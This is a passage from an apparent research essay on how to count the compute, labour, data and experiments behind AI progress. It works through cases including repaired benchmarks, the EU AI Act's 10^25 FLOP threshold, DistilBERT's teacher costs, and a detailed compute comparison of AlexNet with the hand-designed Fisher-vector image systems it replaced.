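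METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of a few hours, whereas Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of twelve hours on METR's tasks in February. The systems and the methods of estimating task length differ, so the gap is only suggestive. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

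### When someone repairs the test

Sometimes old and new systems share a test, but its owners have changed it in between. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the rest are sound, a model that solved 400 problems, none of them faulty, would score 80% on the original test and almost 96% on the 418 good ones. On the Rosetta scale, the same model would go from 1.4 to 3.1 slope-adjusted units above the test's difficulty.

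A fixed target of 80% on SWE-bench Verified therefore requires near-perfect work, and the last few points may measure how well a model guesses what a faulty test accepts. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores rather than lowering them.

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, addressing errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. A model that had solved 20 problems in that tier, all of which survived, would see its score rise from 40% to 46.5%. Any comparison of compute or tokens across that date therefore requires marking the older models' answers again on the new set. In September, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

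### Lamps and light

Economists have the same problem with prices, because shops keep replacing old goods with new ones. A fixed-base index compares every year with one starting year using the same list of goods, so it fails when goods on the list disappear. A chained index compares each year only with the year before, using goods sold in both, and multiplies the year-to-year price ratios together.

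The two can disagree, and so can the corresponding comparisons of compute. Suppose that three invented methods need these amounts:

| | Compute for 20% error | Compute for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 100 | out of reach |
| Method 2 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Method 3 | 40 | 100 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

With method 1's score of 20% error as the fixed base, method 3 needs 0.4 times as much compute as method 1. In a chain, method 2 needs 0.5 times as much as method 1 at 20% error, and method 3 needs 0.1 times as much as method 2 at 10% error, so the chained ratio is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The fixed-base ratio is the right one for someone who still wants 20% error. The chained ratio includes the savings at a score that method 1 never reached, but it isn't the ratio at any single score, and it depends on the choice of links. When no test or score spans the whole period, though,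 a chain may be the only option.

Chaining also misses price drops that occur when a new kind of good replaces an old one. Suppose a gas lamp costs $10 and an electric lamp that gives ten times as much light also costs $10. An index that tracks the gas lamp's price until the switch and the electric lamp's price afterwards shows no change, although light has become ten times cheaper. In a 1996 study of the history of lighting, William Nordhaus avoided this problem by estimating the price of light itself, per lumen-hour (a lumen is a unit of light output). He found that conventional price indexes had missed most of the fall in that price.

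Lumens work as a common unit because they don't depend on what produces the light. Some narrow AI tasks have a similar unit. Misread digits can be counted the same way whether hand-written rules or a neural network made the mistakes, and chess programs of any design can play each other. Hours of human work are an attempt at such a unit for a much wider range of tasks. They are less satisfactory than lumens because the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably show how hard it is for a computer. A person recognises a face in under a second and takes minutes over a long multiplication, but computers mastered the multiplication decades earlier.

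## Counting data, experiments and human labour

A method that looks cheap in compute may need a lot more human work, training data or experiments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that methods A and B do a task equally well. Method A needs 10^18 FLOP and 100 person-years, mostly from experts writing rules. Method B needs 10^22 FLOP and 5 person-years. The matched-performance ratio is 10,000, so on compute alone B looks much worse. Adding the two inputs together requires prices. If a dollar buys p FLOP and a person-year costs w dollars, a method's total cost is

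FLOP / p + w × person-years.

At $200,000 a person-year, the totals are:

| FLOP per dollar | A's compute | A's labour | A's total | B's compute | B's labour | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $10,000 | $20 million | $20 million | $100 million | $1 million | $101 million |
| 10^18 | $1 | $20 million | $20 million | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

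B costs five times as much as A in the top row and a twentieth as much in the bottom row, although neither method has changed. They cost the same when a dollar buys about 5 × 10^14 FLOP. The bottom row assumes compute is only slightly cheaper than it is now. Denain and Wu (2026) assume chip rents and speeds for 2025 that work out to roughly 2 to 8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

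A method can need 10,000 times more compute than another and still be the sensible choice if compute is cheap enough. This fits Sutton's history, in which general methods win as computation gets cheaper. But a dollar total doesn't show whether the resources could actually be bought. A university group with five people can't hire a hundred, and in 1985 nobody could have bought 10^22 FLOP at any price.

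### Writing knowledge down by hand

Cyc is probably the most extreme real example of method A. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write down everyday knowledge as logical statements. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is $100,000 per person-year, or a bit under $7 per statement.

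A FLOP count would miss nearly all of Cyc's cost. At Denain and Wu's prices, ignoring inflation, $200 million would now buy between about 4 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure is about a third of Grok 4's estimated training compute. But Cyc and today's language models have no benchmark score in common, so nobody can say how many FLOP would have replaced Cyc's 2,000 person-years.

### How many people a frontier model takes

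Method B's 5 person-years would be far too few for a leading language model. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Their estimates covered research staff, computing hardware and electricity, from the first experiments to publication.

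| | Share of cost, counting staff's company shares | Share of cost, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29% to 49% | 19% to 33% |
| Hardware | 47% to 64% | 61% to 76% |
| Energy | 2% to 6% | 2% to 7% |

The staff figures are rough. For most of the models, Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical report, assumed that each spent between 5% and 80% of their time on the model, and priced a full year of work at a median of $330,000. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share of costs, 49%, partly because its report lists 941 contributors and partly because Google's own chips cost it relatively little.

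The number of contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, while the cost of hardware over the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million. Staff's share of the cost hardly changed. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but in this case developers used much more of both compute and labour, rather than using more compute to save on staff.

The dollar cost of compute also depends on how it is defined. For GPT-4, the hardware and energy used up in the final training run cost about $40 million, while buying the chips and servers outright would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those based on the hardware and energy used up in the final run. Each method is reasonable for a different question. Cottier and colleagues left the cost of acquiring training data out of all these estimates.

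### Experiments

Cottier and colleagues estimated a whole project's compute by assuming that development took 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run. Later evidence suggests that the figure for a whole company can be much higher.

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models they released.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share used by final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
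|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI total is less reliable because Epoch AI compiled it from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included a projection for the rest of the year.

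These multiples cover everything a company tried, including basic research and models it never released, so they don't directly contradict Cottier's range for a single project. But the estimated staff share depends heavily on the multiple. If the true multiple for the four models were 10, a staff share of 40% would fall to about 13%, assuming the same staff. A company that ran so many more experiments would presumably employ more people, so the real share would be somewhere in between.

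Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for results. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs do, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of its operations, compared with 9.6% of its spending. Final runs' share of MiniMax's spending depends heavily on the training cost of a video model, Hailuo 02, which could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is probably too low because the spending total still includes the experiments on video.

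Counting the compute used for experiments can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose an old method's final run takes 1 unit of compute and its experiments take 9, while a new method's final run takes 0.1 units but its experiments take 12 because nobody yet knows how to make it work. The new method needs a tenth as much compute as the old one for the final run, but about 1.2 times as much in total.

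Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train on, which would also have saved MiniMax some experiments. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion, because they have only three companies and the error bars are wide.

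### Better data or better models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress combine the effects of better training text and better model design. Patel and Han varied the two separately in an experiment published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026.

The study used one published model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on a much larger share of the internet and use more sophisticated filters, such as a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

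Patel and Han trained small models from scratch with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare validation loss, because each text collection gives the model different text to predict, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They found the smallest budget at which each newer combination of text and training recipe matched the score of an older one. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The result for text is roughly consistent with Byrnes's earlier guess that better data gave nanochat an 8-fold reduction in compute over GPT-2.

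They also tested every combination of the seven recipes and seven text collections, at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they conclude that improvements in recipes and in text are mostly independent.

The compute savings don't seem to be independent in the same way. If they were, using both the new text and the new recipe would cut compute by a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). But Patel and Han measured the joint saving at 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The share of the saving credited to each change therefore depends on which change comes first, as it did in Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis of image recognition.

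| Order | Saving from text | Saving from recipe |
|---|---|---|
| New text first | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| New recipe first | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Average over both orders | 7.0 | 2.1 |

*Calculated from Patel and Han's figures. The average is the Shapley value on a logarithmic scale.*

Text gets more credit than the recipe in every row, but the two are nearly equal if the recipe changes first. The joint saving might be small partly because a saving of 44 would mean matching the 2019 score with about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. At that scale all the models are tiny, and even the best combination may do badly.

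Patel and Han give several reasons their result might not hold for large models. Their largest run used about fifty million times less compute than Grok 4. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its training data carefully, while a large model can take in almost everything. Strict filtering could even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. They also think recent model improvements may be valuable mainly because they stop very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't detect.

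The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020s collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 text, perhaps because knowledge of case law is little help on general multiple-choice questions. Different text would probably have done best on a coding test. Patel and Han tried only a limited range of training settings and ran each combination in the seven-by-seven grid only once.

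Patel and Han count 6 × weights × tokens for each model, which leaves out any compute used to filter the text, for example to train a classifier and run it over a large part of the web. The omission hardly matters if hundreds of developers use the filtered text, but it does if one company filters the text for its own model.

#### The case for data

The experiment is similar to one that the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed in August 2025. He suggested training 2022 and 2025 designs on 2022 and 2025 data with the same compute, and said he would bet heavily that the data mattered more. Epoch AI considers his the best argument that data explains most of the measured progress.

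Millidge argues that developers have changed their training data much more than their networks, moving from mostly unfiltered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by AI models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. His example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but gets far better results. As evidence of spending on data, he cites the revenue of around $1 billion at Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI laboratories.

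He compares the newer models to a child whose parents have drilled them for one exam. Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If he is right, the compute saved by better data depends on the benchmark even more than other savings do, because developers choose data with benchmarks in mind. A new model could need a hundredth of the compute to match an older model's score on a maths test, but more compute than the older model used to match it on something nobody measures.

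Millidge's evidence comes mainly from his experience in the field. Epoch AI isn't fully convinced, because some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

### The people who write the data

If better data explains much of the fall in compute, some of the saving has come from human work. Companies now pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions that OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples for AI to learn from. Millidge sees this as a partial return to the era of Cyc, except that the experts now write examples instead of rules.

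Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought post, thinks this matters for forecasts because an efficiency trend that relied on copying human skill could slow once the data matches the best human work. Filtering and expert examples raise data quality toward that level. To go further, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist, which he expects to be possible but harder.

Developers took most training text from the web without paying its writers. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the text used to train 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a word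 costs about a fifth of a cent and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* costs $85,560. Its fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million to produce, nearly 400 times as much.

Writing the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training itself for every model in the study. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. For three of the ten companies examined, writing the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

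At 30 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, a trillion words would take about 280,000 person-years. Method B's 5 person-years in the invented example would look negligible by comparison.

Whether to count the work of writing training text as part of a model's cost depends on what the comparison is for. People wrote most of the text for other reasons, so using it adds almost nothing to a developer's costs. The replacement cost makes sense for Kandpal and Raffel's argument, which is about what developers owe writers. It also makes sense for someone who wants to know how much human effort a method relies on, for example because they plan to use the method in a language or trade where people have written very little.

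The labour of writing a text cancels out when two methods that learn from it are compared, as the LSTMs and transformers were in Gundlach's experiment, but not when one of them is compared with hand-written rules. The same applies to the labour of labelling the photographs in ImageNet.

### Who pays for the teacher

According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT achieves 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. These figures are less certain than they seem, because the original paper, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019), doesn't include the 3% figure or the amount of compute used to train BERT.

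Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained relative of BERT, which took a day on 1,024 V100s, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT's total is 2.9% of RoBERTa's, which is probably where the 3% comes from. If so, DistilBERT's compute as a share of BERT's could be quite different, and is most likely higher.

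The 97% also needs some care because DistilBERT and BERT did not reach the same score. On a set of nine language tests, DistilBERT scored 77.0 and BERT scored 79.5. The gap was wider on one of the nine, which asks whether one statement follows from another, where DistilBERT scored 59.9 and BERT scored 69.3.

DistilBERT benefited substantially from BERT, its teacher model. Sanh and colleagues initialized DistilBERT with every second layer of BERT, then trained it both to reproduce BERT's predictions and to predict missing words. Starting from random weights instead lowered its average score by 3.69 points. Training without BERT's predicted probabilities lowered it by 2.96 points, while training without the missing-word task lowered it by only 0.31.

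One way to charge for the teacher is to divide its compute among its students. If the teacher took T units, each student took S units, and the teacher had n students, then each student's full cost is

S + T / n.

With T = 100 and S = 3, the compute per student is 103 for one student, 13 for ten and 4 for a hundred. If training a small model to the same score without a teacher took 30 (also an invented number), distillation would use less compute in total only with at least four students.

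Epoch AI notes that when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, researchers usually count only the small model's own training, so their estimates of software progress include a large efficiency gain that is partly due to the large model. A company outside the frontier may not know how much compute was used to train the large model. Once AI-written text is on the open web, nobody can trace which model's compute went into it.

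### The European Union's boundary

Regulators have to settle these questions because they use training compute as a legal threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities toward that total, with several exceptions.

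| Compute used for | Counts toward the total? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
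| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during RL | No |

The Commission's compute rule excludes research that improves a model only through lessons that people learn from it. This exclusion removes most of the spending that Denain and Wu found outside the final runs. The rule also leaves out human labour because it covers only compute.

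A hypothetical model shows how much these choices matter. Suppose its training run takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer also uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data, but keeps only a tenth of the samples. Its teacher took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the experiments took 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Running total | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training run only | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Adding the synthetic data the developer kept | 6.5 × 10^24 |
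| Adding the discarded synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Adding the teacher's training | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Adding the experiments | 7.1 × 10^25 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

The Commission's total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer published all of its synthetic data, the total would fall to 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the model and the compute used to make it would be the same. The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which is larger than the gap between this model's total and the threshold.

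DistilBERT is far too small for the threshold to matter, but a large model made the same way would be difficult to classify. DistilBERT's developers started from the teacher's weights, so the rule on reusing weights would add the teacher's training compute. They also distilled it from the same teacher, and the rule on distillation would leave that compute out. The guidelines' annex on training compute doesn't say which rule applies when a developer does both. Lawyers have also interpreted the treatment of distilled models differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the original model's compute is counted for smaller versions of it when a regulator decides whether they are general-purpose models at all.

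## One replacement counted several ways: hand-designed image features and AlexNet

In 2012 AlexNet beat systems that recognised objects in photographs using hand-designed measurements. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold fall in compute after AlexNet, so their figure does not include this change. Developers on both sides published enough about their methods and machines for a rough estimate of the compute involved.

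### How the two kinds of system worked

The standard older approach, according to Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, was to describe many small patches of an image, encode the descriptions as a long list of numbers, and pool them into one list for the whole image. The best published version for the 2010 ImageNet contest came from Xerox. Sánchez and Perronnin, in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, built it in four steps:

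1. Take about 10,000 overlapping patches from the image, at several sizes.
2. Describe each patch with SIFT, a hand-designed recipe that records how strongly and in which directions the brightness changes. Compress the result to 64 numbers.
3. Compare the patches with 1,024 typical kinds of patch, and record how far they differ from each kind in average and in spread. Do this for the whole image and for its top, middle and bottom strips. The result is a Fisher vector of 2 × 64 × 1,024 × 4 = 524,288 numbers.
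4. Give the vector to 1,000 linear classifiers, one for each category of object. Each multiplies the numbers by its own weights and adds them up, and the five highest totals are the system's five guesses.

Only the last step learns from labelled photographs. The full system does all this twice, once with SIFT and once with a description of colour, and averages the results.

AlexNet learns every step from labelled photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with eight layers and 60 million weights. Five convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and three more layers combine the results into a score for each category. Training required about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs and took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

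| Contest | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner (NEC and the University of Illinois) | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Xerox's Fisher vectors, published in 2011 | 25.7% |
| 2010 | One AlexNet | 17.0% |
| 2012 | Best entry using Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| 2012 | One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| 2012 | Average of five AlexNets | 16.4% |
| 2012 | Average of seven, the winning entry | 15.3% |

*Figures from Krizhevsky and colleagues.*

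### AlexNet's training compute

The AlexNet paper doesn't give an operation count, but it describes the network in enough detail to calculate one. The number of multiplications in a convolutional layer is the number of filters, times the number of weights in each filter, times the number of positions where the layer applies each filter.

| Layer | Positions × filters × weights per filter | Multiplications (millions) |
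|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,025 × 96 × 363 | 105 |
| 2 | 729 × 256 × 1,200 | 224 |
| 3 | 169 × 384 × 2,304 | 150 |
| 4 | 169 × 384 × 1,728 | 112 |
| 5 | 169 × 256 × 1,728 | 75 |
| 6 to 8 | all inputs × all outputs | 59 |
| Total | | 724 |

Each multiplication comes with an addition, which makes 1.45 billion operations per image. Training takes about three times as many, so the whole run comes to

3 × 1.45 billion × 1.2 million images × 90 passes ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

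That is about 31% of what the two cards could have done at top speed in five and a half days, which is believable.

Hernandez and Brown's total was lower, at 2.66 × 10^17, mostly because they seem to count a multiplication and its addition as one operation. *On-Chip Optical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives 2.55 billion operations per image, which would make the training total 8.3 × 10^17, about three times Hernandez and Brown's. The per-image count is probably too high for the original network, which was split between two GPUs and left out many connections between the halves.

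These figures are for one network. The 15.3% error that won the contest came from seven networks combined, and training five of them took about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The other two were first trained on ImageNet's full 2011 release of 15 million photographs. The paper doesn't report how many passes they made over those photographs, so the total training compute for the winning entry is unknown.

### The older systems' training compute

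Xerox's system took about 3.5 days on one eight-core server for each of its two kinds of image description. These figures and the description of the method give two rough limits on the system's compute.

If the cores ran at 3 GHz and each could do eight operations per clock cycle, the most that Xeon processors of the time could manage, the server would have done at most about 1.2 × 10^17 operations in seven days. The paper doesn't give the clock speed, so 3 GHz is a guess.

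For the lower limit, count only the steps that the method can't easily avoid:

- Comparing patches with the 1,024 kinds takes about 4 operations per number, so 10,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4 = 2.6 billion per image. For 1.26 million images and two kinds of description, that is 6.6 × 10^15.
- Each classifier made 200 passes, and in each pass it saw its own category's 1,260 or so photographs and as many from other categories. At about 4 operations for each of the 524,288 numbers, 1,000 classifiers and two kinds of description need 2.1 × 10^15.

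The total is about 9 × 10^15. It leaves out the SIFT calculations, but a clever program could have skipped some comparisons. The true figure is probably nearer this end of the range. Sevilla and colleagues often assumed that chips ran at 10% of their top speed, which would give 1.2 × 10^16.

Training one AlexNet therefore took between 4 and 54 times as much compute as training Xerox's system. Both took about the same number of days to train, because AlexNet's two graphics cards could do roughly 16 times as many operations per second as the server.

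The comparison with the 2010 winner gives a different result. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Image Classification*, extracted six sets of features. Each set took 2 to 15 seconds per image on one 2 GHz core, and all six together took 25 to 77 seconds. For 1.2 million images, that is 350 to 1,070 core-days. Training the classifiers then took up to a week on twelve eight-core machines, which adds as much as 670 core-days. If the cores ran at top speed, the total could have reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, five times AlexNet's. At 10% of top speed, it would be 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, a third to a half of AlexNet's.

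The NEC system probably used at least ten times as much compute as Xerox's and still had a higher error. Depending on which of the two is the baseline, one could defend saying that AlexNet needed "50 times more compute than the old methods" or "about the same."

The older methods were also quickly becoming more efficient. *ImageNet classification*, the contest slides by Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010), reports that encoding a typical image the usual way, with sparse coding, took about 10 minutes. The team's approximation took about 2 seconds, a 300-fold saving. Hand-designed features might have kept improving had researchers continued working on them, so deep learning may not deserve credit for the whole 44-fold improvement that came after AlexNet.

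### Matching the old score, and matching the new one

A network like AlexNet could have matched the Xerox system's error of 25.7% with less compute than AlexNet's full training run, which beat that score by almost nine points. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, rebuilt AlexNet and then removed parts of it. Without its third and fourth layers, the network had an error of 22.1% on the 2012 photographs, which seem to be slightly harder than those from 2010. Those two layers account for over a third of the operations, so training without them would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which was more than enough to beat the old score.

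That is 2.5 to 35 times Xerox's compute, but it is only an upper limit on what a network needed. Zeiler and Fergus were testing which layers mattered, not trying to minimize compute, and a smaller network trained for fewer passes might have reached 25.7% with far less. By 2019 the gap had probably closed. Dividing AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 by 44 gives about 1.1 × 10^16, which is near the bottom of the range for Xerox's system, with a better score than Xerox's.

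No older system in these papers reached AlexNet's 17.0%, so there is no ratio at that score. But Sánchez and Perronnin published results for several sizes of their system, so we can draw a rough curve. The last column applies the lower-limit count to each size.

| Numbers per image | Patches per image | Kinds of description | Top-5 error | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1,000 | 1 | 53.8% | 1.0 × 10^14 |
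| 262,144 | 1,000 | 1 | 43.9% | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| 524,288 | 10,000 | 1 | 32.1% | 4.4 × 10^15 |
| 524,288 twice | 10,000 | 2 | 25.7% | 8.7 × 10^15 |

*Errors from Sánchez and Perronnin. The compute is an estimate.*

About 90 times more compute halved the error of hand-designed features. If that trend had continued, another 12-fold increase, to about 10^17 FLOP, would have brought the error down to AlexNet's 17%. On this reading, the old method had not hit a performance ceiling, and it would have matched AlexNet's error with less compute than AlexNet used.

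There are good reasons to doubt the extrapolation. A large part of the improvement came from adding colour, which can happen only once. Ten times more training of the classifiers added only one or two points of accuracy. Lin and colleagues got about 65% accuracy from their best single set of features and 71.8% from all six together, so adding features had diminishing returns. The best Fisher-vector entry in 2012 was still about eight points behind a single AlexNet. But none of this shows where the old method would have stopped improving, and the teams may not have had the machines to go further.

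On a harder version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, Krizhevsky and colleagues report a top-5 error of 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best earlier result. The gap is 20 points, compared with 9 on the easier test, but AlexNet made about a third fewer errors on both.

### Compute for each photograph

Once trained, AlexNet needs 1.45 billion operations to classify an image. Xerox's system needs at least 5.2 billion to encode the patches, and its classifiers need another 2.1 billion. Its total per image could be as high as 55 billion if the two days of feature extraction were spent entirely on the training images, at top speed. By this count, AlexNet used 5 to 38 times less compute per image, although it took more to train.

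However, the 17.0% error comes from running the network on ten versions of each image, made from five crops and their mirror images, and averaging the results. That takes 14.5 billion operations, which could be twice what the older system used or a quarter of it. With a single crop, the error was 1.3 points higher, at 18.3%, but the network was still more accurate than the system it replaced and used much less compute.

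The winning entry, with seven networks and ten crops each, needed about 100 billion operations per image, more than the highest estimate for Xerox's system.

### Labels and features

ImageNet's makers collected its photographs from the web and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. The full collection had over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories. The AlexNet paper doesn't report how long the work took. If each photograph needed ten seconds of human work in total (an invented figure), the contest's 1.2 million would have taken about 3,300 hours, and all 15 million about 42,000 hours, or 21 person-years.

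Labelling work doesn't affect the comparison within the contest, because both kinds of system learned from the same photographs. It would matter to someone paying for labels, because the two methods don't benefit equally from more of them. Sánchez and Perronnin found that a small version of their system gained almost nothing from going from 45,000 training images to 926,000, but AlexNet overfitted badly even with 1.2 million until its developers added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs.

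The labour of designing features is harder to count. David Lowe introduced SIFT in 1999, and many people refined the steps that followed it. But convolutional networks go back to the 1980s, and AlexNet's developers also chose its layers by trial, lowered its learning rate by hand and wrote their own fast code for graphics cards. There is no record of the hours spent on either side. Whichever took more labour, the work on SIFT was done by 2010 and the Xerox team could use it without repeating it, as AlexNet's developers could use decades of earlier work on neural networks.

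### A small benchmark

Caltech-101 is a collection of about 9,100 photographs of 101 kinds of object, and researchers usually train on only 15 or 30 of each kind. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network like AlexNet on these few images alone. They also took a version pre-trained on ImageNet, kept its first seven layers fixed, and trained only a new final layer on Caltech-101.

| System | Accuracy, 15 images per category | Accuracy, 30 images per category |
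|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 22.8% | 46.5% |
| Bo and colleagues, older method | not given | 81.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, older method | 73.2% | 84.3% |
| Network pre-trained on ImageNet | 83.8% | 86.5% |

When trained from scratch, the convolutional network performed far worse than the hand-designed features, and more compute would hardly have helped because there were too few training photographs. With pre-training, the network outperformed the hand-designed features.

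Training the new final layer took 17 minutes, but the pre-training had taken around 12 days on one graphics card, about 1,000 times as long. If all of the pre-training is counted toward Caltech-101, the new method almost certainly needed far more compute than the old one. The pre-training used roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, assuming the card was as busy as AlexNet's two were. An older system would have had to run a 2 GHz core at top speed for almost three hours per photograph to use that much on 3,000 photographs.

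The pre-training compute can be divided among tasks, just as a teacher model's compute can be divided among its students. Zeiler and Fergus used pre-trained networks on two other small collections as well as on ImageNet. An even split among the four datasets would give each about three days. With a thousand tasks, each share would be about as small as the 17 minutes.

The same goes for labels. The older method needed labels for about 3,000 Caltech photographs, while the pre-trained network also depended on 1.3 million from ImageNet, so the two methods required different amounts of labelling labour. Later users recover much of this labour by needing fewer labels for their own tasks. On Caltech-256, a similar collection with more categories, the pre-trained network needed 6 photographs per category to beat the best older method trained on 60.

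Zeiler and Fergus point out that the older methods also relied on outside images. For example, the settings of HOG, a relative of SIFT, came from experiments on photographs of pedestrians. The point is fair, but those experiments were surely tiny compared with ImageNet.

It isn't clear which older method did best on Caltech-101 or how much compute it used. Zeiler and Fergus credit the best older result, 84.3%, to a paper on sparse coding, while *Table of results for Caltech 101 dataset*, a list reposted by Jarckry (2018), credits it to a 2009 method that combines many kernels (measures of similarity between images). The two methods could have used very different amounts of compute.

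The new method didn't win on every benchmark. On PASCAL 2012, where one photograph can show several objects, the pre-trained network averaged 79.0% and the best competition entry 82.2%. Zeiler and Fergus think their network scored lower partly because it gives only one answer per image.

### The verdict under each choice

| How the compute is counted | Did the new method need more or less? | Basis |
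|---|---|---|
| Training, at Xerox's score | Probably more, by at most 35 times | Derived |
| Training, at AlexNet's score | No older system reached it | Cannot be given |
| Training, one AlexNet against Xerox's system | 4 to 54 times more | Derived |
| Training, one AlexNet against NEC's system | Probably 2 to 3 times more, possibly less | Derived |
| Training, winning 2012 entry against Xerox's system | At least 20 times more | Derived |
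| Days of training | About the same (5 to 6 days on two graphics cards, 7 on one server) | Measured |
| Per photograph, one crop | 5 to 38 times less | Derived |
| Per photograph, ten crops | Between twice as much and a quarter as much | Derived |
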